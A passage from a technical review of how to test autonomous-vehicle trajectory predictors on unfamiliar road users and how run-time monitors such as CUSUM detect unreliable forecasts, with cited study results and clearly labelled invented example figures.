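A predictor may have a higher error on a new type of road user simply because that type moves faster. Suppose its final error is 2.4 m for held-out e-scooter riders and 0.8 m for pedestrians. If its error is 2.1 m for cyclists travelling at the same speed as the scooters, most of the gap comes from speed, and only 0.3 m could be due to type.

A tester can pair each held-out track with one from a familiar type. The two should have similar speeds, turns, history lengths, numbers of neighbours and locations. Pairing tracks by their observed history shows whether the predictor makes worse forecasts for the new type from the same evidence. Pairing them by their future path as well shows whether it predicts the same movement less accurately when an unfamiliar road user makes it.

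Matching can remove differences that the test should measure. For example, wheelchair users may turn on the spot more often than pedestrians do, which would be part of what makes them unfamiliar. Comparing them only with pedestrians who turn equally sharply would hide that difference. The results should also include the unmatched error, because it reflects what would happen on the road.

The predictor's confidences need a separate check. Suppose it draws a region around each forecast that should contain the true position 80% of the time. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the true positions fall inside. If only 45% do for wheelchair users, a planner that relies on the regions will leave too little room. Brier-minFDE is a poor substitute for this check because its confidence penalty is at most 1 m, which hardly matters when the distance error is 8 m.

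The results should also include the worst cases, for example the error that 5% of the held-out road users exceed. A more direct measure of danger is how often a road user entered the vehicle's planned path when none of the likely forecasts had it doing so.

Finally, the test should run once with human-checked tracks and once with tracks from a detector and tracker that never trained on the type. The first run measures the predictor's errors alone. In the second, a road user who gets no forecast has to count as a miss. If the tracker loses 14 of 40 wheelchair users and the predictor misses 6 of the other 26, the miss rate is 50%, but counting only those with a forecast would give 23%.

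### An invented example

All the figures in this table are invented. Predictor A uses class labels and Predictor B does not, and neither has trained on wheelchair users. Predictor C is the same as A but has trained on all types.

| Invented results | Number | Constant velocity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, minFDE (m) | 8,000 | 6.00 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.50 |
| Pedestrians, minFDE (m) | 1,500 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
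| Cyclists, minFDE (m) | 460 | 3.50 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.60 |
| Wheelchair users, minFDE (m) | 40 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| **All road users, minFDE (m)** | 10,000 | 5.18 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Wheelchair users: miss rate | 40 | 40% | 70% | 30% | 15% |
| Wheelchair users: error that 5% exceed (m) | 40 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Wheelchair users: true position inside the 80% region | 40 | – | 35% | 60% | 80% |

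A's overall average error is slightly lower than B's and only about a centimetre higher than C's. This average does not show A's failure on wheelchair users, for whom A's error is twice that of a straight-line prediction and its $g$ is −2, compared with 0.4 for B.

With so few wheelchair users, some of these differences could be due to chance. For a miss rate $p$ among $n$ independent road users, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. B's miss rate of 30% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 16% to 44%. A's miss rate of 70% is clearly worse. C's range is about 4% to 26%, which overlaps with B's, so the difference between B and C could be chance. The figures for the worst 5% depend on only two people. If the 40 tracks came from only ten people, each recorded several times, all the ranges would be wider.

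### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers test predictors on a new dataset much more often than on a type of road user left out of training. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, trained predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo. They converted both datasets to five seconds of history and removed map details found in only one. They then scored predictions for one fully observed road user per scene over 4.1 seconds.

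The researchers compared two existing predictors, Forecast-MAE and QCNet, with their own, called EP for "Everything Polynomial". EP represents histories, lanes and forecasts as polynomials, which are smooth curves defined by a few numbers. Five seconds of history normally contain 50 positions, but EP replaces them with a fifth-degree curve that has six control points. Small measurement errors mostly disappear in the fit, so the network has less opportunity to learn them. The network then predicts position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead, and a sixth-degree curve connects these to the current position.

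EP has about 345,000 parameters, compared with 1.9 million for Forecast-MAE and 7.6 million for QCNet. The EP-Q version learns to forecast several paths for every road user in the scene, as QCNet does, while EP-F concentrates on the road user chosen for scoring, as Forecast-MAE does.

When the test data changed from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, minADE rose by 70% for Forecast-MAE, 29% for QCNet and 8% for EP-Q. Forecast-MAE had no pre-training in this test, so its poor result is not evidence against masking.

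In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) then trained the predictors on Waymo and tested them on Argoverse 2. The Waymo training set had 472,235 examples, more than twice as many as Argoverse 2, so they expected the predictors to transfer better. Instead, minADE rose by 102% for QCNet and 70% for EP-Q when the test moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

They suggest two reasons. Waymo normally supplies only 1.1 seconds of history, and extending this to five seconds may have moved some difficult manoeuvres out of the forecast period, making the training task too easy. The Waymo tracks also contain less noise, so the predictors had less practice with imperfect positions. Neither study isolates these effects.

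The percentages compare scores on two different test sets, so they reflect any difference in difficulty between the sets as well as the effect of unfamiliar data. Comparing predictors on the same test set avoids this problem. The table combines the two studies' minFDE figures, in metres. The figures in brackets show the increase over a predictor trained on the test dataset.

| Predictor | Tested on Waymo: trained on Waymo | trained on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Argoverse 2: trained on Argoverse 2 | trained on Waymo |
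|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 (+46%) | 0.70 | 1.21 (+73%) |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 | 1.54 (+85%) | 0.79 | 1.37 (+73%) |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.38 (+67%) | 0.87 | 1.33 (+54%) |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.15 (+43%) | 0.92 | 1.20 (+30%) |

When tested on Waymo, EP-Q and QCNet now lose about the same amount of accuracy from training on another dataset, and QCNet still has the lower error. On Argoverse 2, EP-Q loses much less, mainly because it was less accurate than QCNet when both were trained on that dataset. When both are trained on Waymo instead, their errors on Argoverse 2 are almost equal. The comparison is imperfect because the first study trained the models for six-second forecasts and the second for 4.1-second forecasts. Memory limits in the second study also restricted QCNet to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene.

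Polynomials made a small predictor competitive with one more than 20 times its size. They helped most when predictors were scored only on their most likely path. After training on Argoverse 2, EP-Q's final error for that path on Waymo was 2.94 m, compared with 3.37 m for QCNet. But the evidence that polynomials make predictors more robust is weaker than it looks from the 8% figure.

Training on every road user in the scene had a larger effect in the first study. It reduced QCNet's minFDE on Waymo to 1.02 m, from 1.38 m when the model learned only from the road user chosen for scoring. This might help with unseen types too, because the chosen road users are a narrow sample of traffic. Adding mirror images of the training scenes slightly improved EP-F's predictions on Argoverse 2 but made them slightly worse on Waymo, so a gain on familiar data does not guarantee a gain on other data.

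None of these tests withheld a type of road user from training. EP also receives the road user's type as an input, and Yao and colleagues chose the degree of its history curves to suit vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. If a dog darts sideways and stops within half a second, those curves could smooth away much of the movement.

#### Separate scores by type in Taiwan

For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded 17.5 hours of traffic by drone at six places in Taiwan, where motor scooters outnumbered cars. They tested MTR on these recordings and scored each type of road user separately. The table gives MTR's Brier-minFDE after training on part of the Waymo data, on SinD (drone recordings from China) or on HetroD itself.

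| Road user | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SinD | Trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3.64 | 2.55 | 0.83 |
| Motor scooters and motorcycles | 8.69 | 4.63 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.26 |

The predictor trained on Waymo had by far its highest error on motor scooters and motorcycles, which weave between cars and change lanes abruptly. Compared with the predictor trained on HetroD, its error was about 4 times as high for vehicles, 7 times for two-wheelers and 11 times for pedestrians. Pedestrians had the lowest error but the highest ratio, so a test needs a comparison model for each type.

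The locations, the camera's viewpoint and local driving habits all changed along with the mix of types. Even when MTR was trained and tested on HetroD alone, its error was 0.44 m when the test locations also appeared in the training set and 1.17 m when they did not. Some of the apparent benefit of training on HetroD may therefore come from training on the junctions used in the test. Training and testing at different times of day made almost no difference.

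### Withholding situations

*LongComp* uses only Waymo data and withholds traffic situations. It describes each road user's situation in two parts. The "ego" context includes the road user's motion, lane and distance from things such as crossings and stop signs. The "social" context includes the density of traffic and the positions, speeds and possible conflict points of nearby road users. For each part, a clustering algorithm sorts the situations into 11 groups, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

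In the closed-world test, each context appears in training but the combination does not. In the open-world test, at least one of the two contexts never appears in training. MTR's minFDE rose from 4.63 to 4.99 m (7.8%) in the closed-world test and from 4.33 to 5.15 m (19.0%) in the open-world test.

To control for difficulty, the method measures how far off a simple straight-line filter would be for each road user, sorts road users into levels by that error, and averages the scores across levels so that easy cases can't dominate. Both test sets were about 20% harder than the familiar data by this measure, so the larger open-world increase probably comes from the missing contexts.

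Two additions to MTR together reduced its error (minFDE) slightly, from 4.99 to 4.84 m in the closed-world test and from 5.15 to 5.01 m in the open-world test. One mixes the outputs of small network modules according to the context, and the other trains the network to predict how difficult each case will be.

A mobility scooter may resemble the closed-world case, because it combines roughly a cyclist's speed with car-like steering, and a predictor may have learned about both. A horse stepping sideways is closer to the open-world case. But the percentages don't apply to either, because every withheld road user was a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. The method also divides the data by road user instead of by scene, so a road user in the test set can have been a neighbour of one in the training set. A test on held-out types has to prevent this.

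### From pedestrians to a mixed campus

*TRAJEVO* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short forecasting programs. The system tests each program, and the language model then combines or changes the better ones, using statistics on which of each program's 20 forecasts came closest. One resulting program mostly continues a road user's recent average velocity with small variations, but also tries paths that turn, slow down or avoid other people.

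The programs were developed on ETH-UCY, a set of five pedestrian recordings, and tested without changes on the Stanford Drone Dataset. The errors are for the best of 20 forecasts, except in the single-path row.

| Method | ETH-UCY minADE (m) | Stanford Drone minADE (pixels) | Stanford Drone minFDE (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajEvo (evolved rules) | 0.36 | 12.65 | 24.14 |
| EigenTrajectory (neural) | 0.21 | 14.55 | 25.71 |
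| MoFlow (neural) | 0.20 | 17.14 | 28.56 |
| Trajectron++ (neural) | 0.31 | 46.84 | 70.71 |
| Constant velocity, 20 variations | 0.47 | 16.28 | 31.84 |
| Constant velocity, single path | 0.52 | 18.82 | 37.95 |

The evolved rules were more accurate than all three neural predictors on Stanford Drone, although all three had beaten them on the pedestrian data. They beat EigenTrajectory by a moderate 13% on minADE and 6% on minFDE. EigenTrajectory also beat constant velocity, so not every simple rule transfers better than every neural network. Trajectron++'s errors were so large that the change from metres to pixels may have contributed to them. A rule that extends the observed velocity works equally well in either unit, but a network trained on distances in metres needs a correct conversion.

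This test may include new types as well as a new place, because about a third of the road users in the Stanford data are bicyclists. Zhao and colleagues do not report errors for bicyclists separately. If their test data kept the dataset's usual mix, scoring bicyclists and skateboarders separately would bring the experiment close to a test on held-out types, with little extra work.

### From new places to new types

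A new city mainly changes how often each observation $x$ occurs. It has less effect on $p(y\mid x)$, the probabilities of the paths that follow, because a car steers the same way everywhere, though local driving habits also change what road users do next. A new type of road user can change $p(y\mid x)$ by moving in different ways. For example, after five seconds of slow, straight motion, a wheelchair user might turn on the spot, which a car can't do.

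A bad result in a new place is more informative about unseen types than a good one. If a predictor does worse than a straight-line prediction for ordinary cars from another dataset, there is little reason to trust it with a horse. A good result may only mean that the predictor has learned how cars move. This could be true of PerReg+, whose gain on a new dataset was measured only for vehicles. Cross-dataset tests are therefore useful for rejecting weak predictors before the more laborious held-out-type test, but they can't replace it.

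### Recordings of rare road users

Testing a predictor on a type of road user left out of its training requires trajectories, which much of the available e-scooter data lacks. The MicroVision dataset of Rasch and Pai contains 5,091 e-scooter riders in separate images, so it can be used to test a detector but not a motion predictor. *Machine Learning in Micromobility* (Yan, Kaundanya and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 datasets on bicycles, e-scooters and similar vehicles. Fifteen were tables, mostly of trips or usage, six were images or video, and one combined several kinds of data. A trip record may show where a rental scooter started and finished, but not how it crossed a junction.

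Researchers in Indianapolis recorded e-scooter riders from a car and from the scooters. According to *Risk assessment and mitigation of e-scooter crashes with naturalistic driving data* (2022), the public release consisted of a rider-detection benchmark and a classifier. Mathew, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving*, do have trajectories, from about ten hours of driving in the same city, but they marked positions only once a second and filled the gaps with smooth curves. A rider at 4.5 m/s travels 4.5 m between marks, so a quick swerve could be lost. Because the recordings contained no near-collisions, the team simulated dangerous encounters in which the rider moves according to a formula. Testing a predictor on those encounters would partly measure how well it matches that formula.

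*DeepUrban* (2026) has more suitable recordings. It contains trajectories recorded by drones at three places in Germany and one in the United States, and covers 14 types of road user, including e-scooters.

| Recordings | Less common road users | Usable for trajectory tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 sensor data | wheelchairs, strollers, dogs, wheeled devices and their riders | yes |
| nuScenes | mobility devices | yes, but outside the official prediction task |
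| Stanford Drone | about 300 skateboarders and 200 carts | yes, with few examples |
| *DeepUrban* | e-scooters | yes |
| HetroD | motor scooters, tricycles | yes |
| Indianapolis encounters | e-scooters | only roughly, because of the one-second gaps |
| MicroVision | e-scooters | no |

The Argoverse 2 sensor dataset is probably the best starting point for testing predictors on wheelchairs and dogs. Its official end-to-end forecasting evaluation covers 26 classes and uses three-second forecasts. A researcher could exclude one of these classes from a predictor's training, then test the predictor on every example of that class. The comparison model does train on that class, so the researcher would have to train it several times, each time leaving out a different portion of the examples for testing.

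Horses and animal-drawn carts appear to be missing from public trajectory data. In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues give carts on rural roads as an example of a road user that may be absent from a predictor's training data. A few dozen recorded tracks of carts would be enough to test whether an existing predictor does better than a straight-line prediction, though not enough to train one.

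## Detecting unreliable forecasts while driving

No test before release can include every type of road user that a vehicle will meet, so the vehicle also needs a warning when a forecast becomes unreliable during driving. Software that provides this warning is called a run-time monitor. It is needed because an unreliable forecast may look normal. A predictor that never trained on wheelchair users can still return a smooth path along the pavement with high confidence, and the planner will rely on that path unless something else indicates a problem.

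### Why class confidence is an incomplete signal

Low confidence in the class label is the simplest sign of an unreliable forecast to check, but it misses many unfamiliar objects. *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025) reports that models with a fixed list of classes tend to assign known classes to objects of unknown classes with high confidence.

There are better methods for recognising unfamiliar objects. The method in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) scored 7.6% better than the highest class probability on a measure of how many unknown objects pass as known. In one scene it flagged a signboard as unfamiliar instead of accepting it as a pedestrian. *ALOOD* (2026) trains another method only on scenes without the nine nuScenes classes that the official detection task leaves out, then tests it on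 those classes. This tests object detection on unseen types, but it doesn't test forecasting.

The accuracy of a forecast does not depend only on whether the object is familiar. A stroller pushed steadily along a pavement is easy to predict even if the classifier has no class for it. The towed pickup in Phoenix was an ordinary vehicle, but its forecast was wrong. A monitor that checks only class confidence could slow the vehicle for the stroller and fail to react to the pickup.

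### Adding up forecast errors

A monitor can instead compare forecasts with what road users then do. Single errors are a poor guide, because even a good predictor is sometimes wrong. Cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, looks for errors that stay high. At each step it adds the amount by which the latest error $e_t$ exceeds a reference value $r$, and it never lets the sum $W$ fall below zero:

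$$W_t=\max(0,\;W_{t-1}+e_t-r)$$

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. With a reference of 1 m and a threshold of 3 m, five errors might give these sums.

| Step | Error (m) | Error minus reference (m) | Sum (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 (alarm) |

The floor at zero keeps a run of good forecasts from delaying a later alarm. Without it, a hundred errors of 0.5 m would take the sum to −50 m, and the monitor would need more than 40 errors of about 2.2 m to raise an alarm.

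The standard version adds $\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}$ instead, where $f$ is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions and $g$ is their distribution after the change. If $f$ and $g$ are normal distributions with means of 0.5 m and 1.5 m and a standard deviation of 1 m each, this expression equals $e_t-1$, as in the example.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the delay, when false alarms are rare, as roughly $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $D$ measures how much the two error distributions differ. For the two bell curves $D$ is 0.5, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 4.6 steps.

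In one test, a shift began at step 490 and the alarm came at step 504. With false alarms held at the same level for every method, CUSUM took an average of three steps to detect a shift when it had the full distributions and eight when it had only their means and variances. A method based on a moving average took 15.

### Three newer detectors

Forecast errors that are normal at a crowded junction would be a warning sign on a quiet motorway. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) found that errors fall into a low group and a high group, and that traffic switches between them. Their Mode-Aware CUSUM method assigns the latest error to the more likely group and compares it with what is normal for that group. It keeps a separate running sum and threshold for each group, and adjusts each threshold to how much the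 group's recent errors have varied.

This should reduce false alarms in difficult traffic, but it could also hide an unfamiliar type of road user. The method chooses the group from the error alone, so the large errors that a wheelchair user causes may at first look like those in an ordinary busy scene.

The second detector, DC-MMD, also responds to changes in the order of errors. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) models familiar errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches between low-error and high-error with fixed probabilities, and each state produces its own range of errors. DC-MMD examines pairs of consecutive errors, so it can distinguish the sequence 0.5, 0.5, 2, 2 from 0.5, 2, 0.5, 2, which contains the same errors but different pairs.

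DC-MMD collects errors in blocks of 50 and measures how far the pairs in each block differ from those in the training data. It subtracts a small offset from that difference and adds the result to a running sum, as CUSUM does. For a threshold $b$ and block length $m$, Guo and Su give two guarantees:

$$\text{average time to a false alarm}\;\ge\; m\,e^{qb}$$

$$\text{average delay}\;\le\;\frac{m}{s}\left(\frac{b}{s}+\sqrt d\right),\qquad s=\sqrt d-\sqrt a$$

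Here $d$ is the amount by which the shift exceeds the offset, $a$ allows for random variation within a block, and $q$ is a positive constant. Raising the threshold therefore lengthens the time between false alarms exponentially but increases the limit on the delay only linearly.

The guarantees assume that familiar errors follow the hidden Markov model, that the training data describe them well, that each state can switch to the other, and that the shift $d$ is larger than the offset $a$. DC-MMD can be used without knowing what errors will look like after the change, which is useful for a type of road user that nobody has recorded. But the upper limit on the detection delay grows to infinity as $d$ falls towards $a$. With blocks of 50 errors, $a$ is at least 0.2, so the guarantee is of little use for small shifts.

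The third detector, from *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026), uses an extra network trained to forecast the second half of a road user's observed history from the first half. Since the second half is already known, the detector can check this forecast without waiting to see what the road user does next. Its score is the size of a gradient, which measures how sensitive the forecasting loss is to changes in the network's internal numbers. A large gradient should indicate unfamiliar motion. The calculation takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and leaves the vehicle's own predictor unchanged.

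#### Results

The table uses AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen shifted case than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| | Mode-Aware CUSUM | DC-MMD | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift tested | small changes to recorded tracks, chosen to mislead the predictor | similar changes of up to 1 m | new cities and weather; withheld turns and speeds; simulated crashes |
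| Delay | 8.2 to 12.4 steps | about 17 steps | not reported |
| False alarms | rate of about 0.035 | 24% to 39% of familiar cases, when it catches 95% of shifted ones | not reported |
| AUROC | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.71 for new cities and weather |
| Best competing method | ordinary CUSUM, 0.87 to 0.89 | Mode-Aware CUSUM, 0.77 to 0.88 | likelihood of internal features, 0.57 |

None of these tests withheld a type of road user from training, so they provide no direct evidence about unseen types. The altered tracks in the first two studies also favour detectors that rely on prediction errors. In the DC-MMD study, moving positions by half a metre on average raised the predictor's mean error from 1.17 to 2.89 m. A wheelchair user who usually moves like a pedestrian and occasionally turns on the spot would raise the error less consistently.

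The most relevant delay for Mode-Aware CUSUM is 12.4 steps, because that version had no information about errors after the change, though it still assumed a minimum increase in error. Guo and Su define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average number of steps to a false alarm, so 0.035 would mean one about every 29 steps. In a separate simulation, errors switched randomly between the groups, with probabilities that depended on the current group. False alarms were about 2,200 steps apart, and the delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM. The two tests must have used very different thresholds or ways of counting. When the group never changed, Mode-Aware CUSUM reduced the delay only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps.

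DC-MMD cut the delay by 15% to 35% compared with other error-based detectors at similar false-alarm levels. However, when the errors after the change were unknown, a simpler CUSUM with a well-chosen minimum increase did just as well, with a delay of 16.4 steps against 16.7 for DC-MMD. A delay of about 17 steps is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which uses separate blocks of 50 steps. If shifts begin at random moments, the average wait for a block to end is already about 25 steps. Guo and Su mention overlapping blocks when they discuss computing time, and they may have used them in the tests too.

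The gradient score was clearly better than its competitors on new cities and weather, but with an AUROC of 0.71 it still ranks a familiar case above an unfamiliar one 29% of the time. On Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast tracks from training and obtained AUROCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.79, compared with 0.61, 0.55 and 0.71 for the best competing outlier detectors. But the results varied between training runs, and the withheld movements often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what happened with new cities, so a developer could not rely on a large gradient to indicate unfamiliar motion.

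In simulated driving, the score separated safe episodes from ones that ended in a crash a second later, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in three road layouts. The crashes came from a simple learned driving policy, so the result is evidence about detecting a planner's failures, not about forecasting unusual road users.

### When the alarm comes too late

A forecast's error can be measured only after the road user has moved. The average error of a six-second forecast is therefore not known until six seconds after the forecast is made. The delays in the table exclude this wait because they are measured in steps in the sequence of errors.

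On nuScenes, which has two annotated positions per second, Guo and colleagues' predictors forecast 12 steps, or six seconds, ahead. The first complete error can therefore be measured only after six seconds, and a delay of 12.4 steps adds about six more. A pedestrian may cross the road in less time. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system first detected the woman only 5.6 seconds before impact.

A monitor could check shorter forecasts. With ten positions per second and forecasts one second ahead, the same number of steps would take about 2.2 seconds. Checking forecasts only 0.1 seconds ahead would be faster still, but a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves just 15 cm in that time, and the tracked position could be off by about as much. Each of these checks would therefore provide less evidence, and the monitor might need more of them.

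A monitor can also react to a single error if it is dangerous. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) score the vehicle's plan under many sampled forecasts, with higher scores for closer or riskier encounters. At each later step, they recompute the score from what actually happened. The monitor raises an alarm if this score is higher than nearly all the predicted ones. It therefore reacts when a car unexpectedly turns into the vehicle's lane, but not when one unexpectedly turns away.

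They tested this on 2,568 forecasts from simulated driving based on real recordings, after labelling the harmful errors by hand.

| Monitor | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cost (Farid and colleagues) | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Possible collision if the other road user acts as an adversary | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Short time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Low likelihood of the observed motion | 45.9% | 24.5% |

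The method in the last row comes closest to monitoring forecast accuracy alone, and it did worst by far because many surprising movements are harmless. Checking the effect on the plan also helps with unseen types of road user because it needs no class label. But the monitor can detect a problem only after some of the dangerous movement has happened. If a wheelchair user turns into the road 10 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s, the vehicle is one second away, and even one step of delay uses up part of that second.

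### Signals available at once

For short encounters, a monitor needs signals that don't depend on the road user's future.

| Signal | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | an object that the classifier can't place | a wrong label with high confidence |
| Spread of the forecast | several plausible futures | false confidence on unfamiliar data |
| Likelihood of the predictor's internal features | a scene unlike the training data | an unfamiliar scene may have a good forecast |
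| Gradient score on past motion | recent movement that is hard to forecast | needs enough history, and its direction can reverse |
| Conflict between object and grid forecasts | movement missing from the object forecast | both may use the same faulty lidar data |

A predictor's own uncertainty is the easiest of these to obtain, but it comes from the same training data as the forecast. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), predictors' stated uncertainty generally matched their actual errors less well on datasets they had not been trained on. The method in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) adds a separate check, which models how common each combination of internal features was in training. This is the competing method that scored 0.57 on new cities and weather, which is only slightly better than guessing.

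A monitor may not need access to a network's internal features. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained monitors to predict when a system that plans the vehicle's path would make a large error. A monitor that used internal features had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the vehicle's state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. They found the same pattern for a network that maps lanes. The study did not test forecasts of other road users, but its comparison is worth repeating for them. Before adding a complex monitor, a developer should check whether it does better than simple measures such as the road user's speed, the length of its history and the distance between its forecast and a straight line.

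No signal in the table has a published result on forecasts for unseen types of road user. Combining several signals makes sense because they fail for different reasons, but each extra signal can add false alarms.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

Guo and Su leave the response to an unreliable forecast for future work. The mildest option is to keep the forecast but widen the region around it. Conformal prediction sets the size of this region from past errors. For example, given 99 comparable errors, a circle around the forecast with a radius equal to the 90th smallest error will contain the next true position with at least 90% probability. If that error is 2 m, the planner keeps clear of everything within 2 m of the forecast position.

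This guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 99 earlier ones. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, use a larger radius:

$$C_{\text{robust}}=C+\Delta(r)$$

$C$ is the ordinary radius and $\Delta(r)$ is an extra margin for shifts up to size $r$. To keep the margin small, the method generates artificial data for the current conditions, such as heavier traffic. This works if a designer can measure the condition and model its effect. For a type of road user that nobody has recorded, the designer has no motion to imitate and no basis for choosing $r$. Widening the region is still a sensible precaution, but the guarantee no longer applies.

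The planner can also use only the early part of a forecast. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) estimates the point after which a predicted path becomes unreliable and discards the path beyond it. The vehicle then has to drive slowly enough to react within the time the shortened forecast covers.

A reachable set covers every position that a road user could physically reach. If a road user can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction, their true position can differ from a constant-velocity forecast by up to 1 m after one second and 9 m after three. This method requires no class label, but a circle with a 9 m radius would block most streets.

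Some methods adjust the size of the region a road user is predicted to occupy according to how well the motion model has worked so far. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a robot leaves more space when a person departs from the expected motion. With fixed confidence in its model, the robot was either too cautious or came dangerously close to the person. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies a similar idea to reachable sets in driving examples. These methods react only after observing a departure from the model, so a designer might start with a larger region for an unfamiliar road user and shrink it as the forecasts prove accurate.

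Slowing down helps even if the monitor gives no information about what the road user will do. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs about 21 m to stop from 50 km/h but only about 9 m from 30 km/h. The vehicle can also move over to leave more space or wait behind a slow road user instead of overtaking.

The strongest response is to stop or hand control to a simpler fallback system. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that do this when the planned path conflicts with the predicted motion of other road users. These monitors can catch a bad plan but not a bad forecast, because they may rely on that same forecast. Handing control to a person, as Guo and colleagues suggest, requires an attentive driver with enough time to act.

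A more cautious vehicle can also change how other people behave. A pedestrian may step into the road because the vehicle has slowed down. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) points out that these reactions shift the data that the forecast regions depend on, and proposes updating the regions repeatedly as behaviour changes.

### The cost of false alarms

Unnecessary braking can cause the kind of crash that a monitor is supposed to prevent. According to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, Amazon's self-driving company Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles that could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. NHTSA listed four crashes and three injuries when it closed its investigation. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the investigation began after two rear-end collisions that injured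 motorcyclists. The recall does not attribute the braking to a forecast monitor, but a monitor that brakes hard at every alarm would create the same danger. Uber suppressed braking to avoid this problem, but that created another risk.

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful errors are rare. In the test by Farid and colleagues, 3.5% of the forecasts contained a harmful error. At that rate, 1,000 forecasts would include 35 with harmful errors. Their monitor would catch about 32 of them but also flag 81 harmless forecasts, so seven in ten alarms would be false. The proportion of false alarms would be higher on ordinary roads, where harmful errors are probably rarer.

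False alarms become more frequent as a vehicle monitors more road users. The simulation of Mode-Aware CUSUM had one false alarm every 2,200 steps, which is one every 3.7 minutes at ten steps per second. At that rate, a vehicle that monitors 20 road users separately would get one about every 11 seconds, if their false alarms are independent.

Requiring several monitors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses many more harmful errors. Farid and colleagues combined four monitors. When all four had to agree, they flagged 1.5% of harmless cases and missed 61.6% of harmful errors. When any one could raise the alarm, they flagged 15.2% of harmless cases and missed 8.7% of harmful errors.

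A graded response is a better compromise than braking at a single alarm. Guo and colleagues propose several thresholds as future work. At the lowest one, the vehicle could widen the forecast region and ease off the accelerator, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It could brake gently if the errors continue, and brake hard only if the road user could soon reach the vehicle's path. The vehicle would then barely change its speed for an unfamiliar road user on the far pavement, but it would slow down if that person approached the kerb, even before the monitor had enough evidence to confirm that the forecasts were unreliable.

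## Judging what this means for vehicle reliability

A bad forecast for an unfamiliar road user leads to an injury only if the vehicle meets that road user, the error makes the vehicle's planned path unsafe, every other safeguard fails, and the contact is hard enough to hurt someone. There is very little data on any of these conditions for rare types of road user.

### From a bad forecast to an injury

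The expected number of injuries per mile is a product of five quantities:

$$R=\lambda\,q\,a\,s\,h$$

$\lambda$ is the number of encounters per mile with this type of road user, and $q$ is the share of those encounters in which the forecast is seriously wrong. $a$ is the probability that such an error makes the planned path unsafe, $s$ is the probability that nothing else then prevents contact, and $h$ is the probability that contact causes an injury.

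As an example with invented values, suppose a vehicle meets a wheelchair user once per 10,000 miles and gets the forecast badly wrong 20% of the time. If $a$ is 5%, $s$ is 10% and $h$ is 30%, the result is one injury per 33 million miles.

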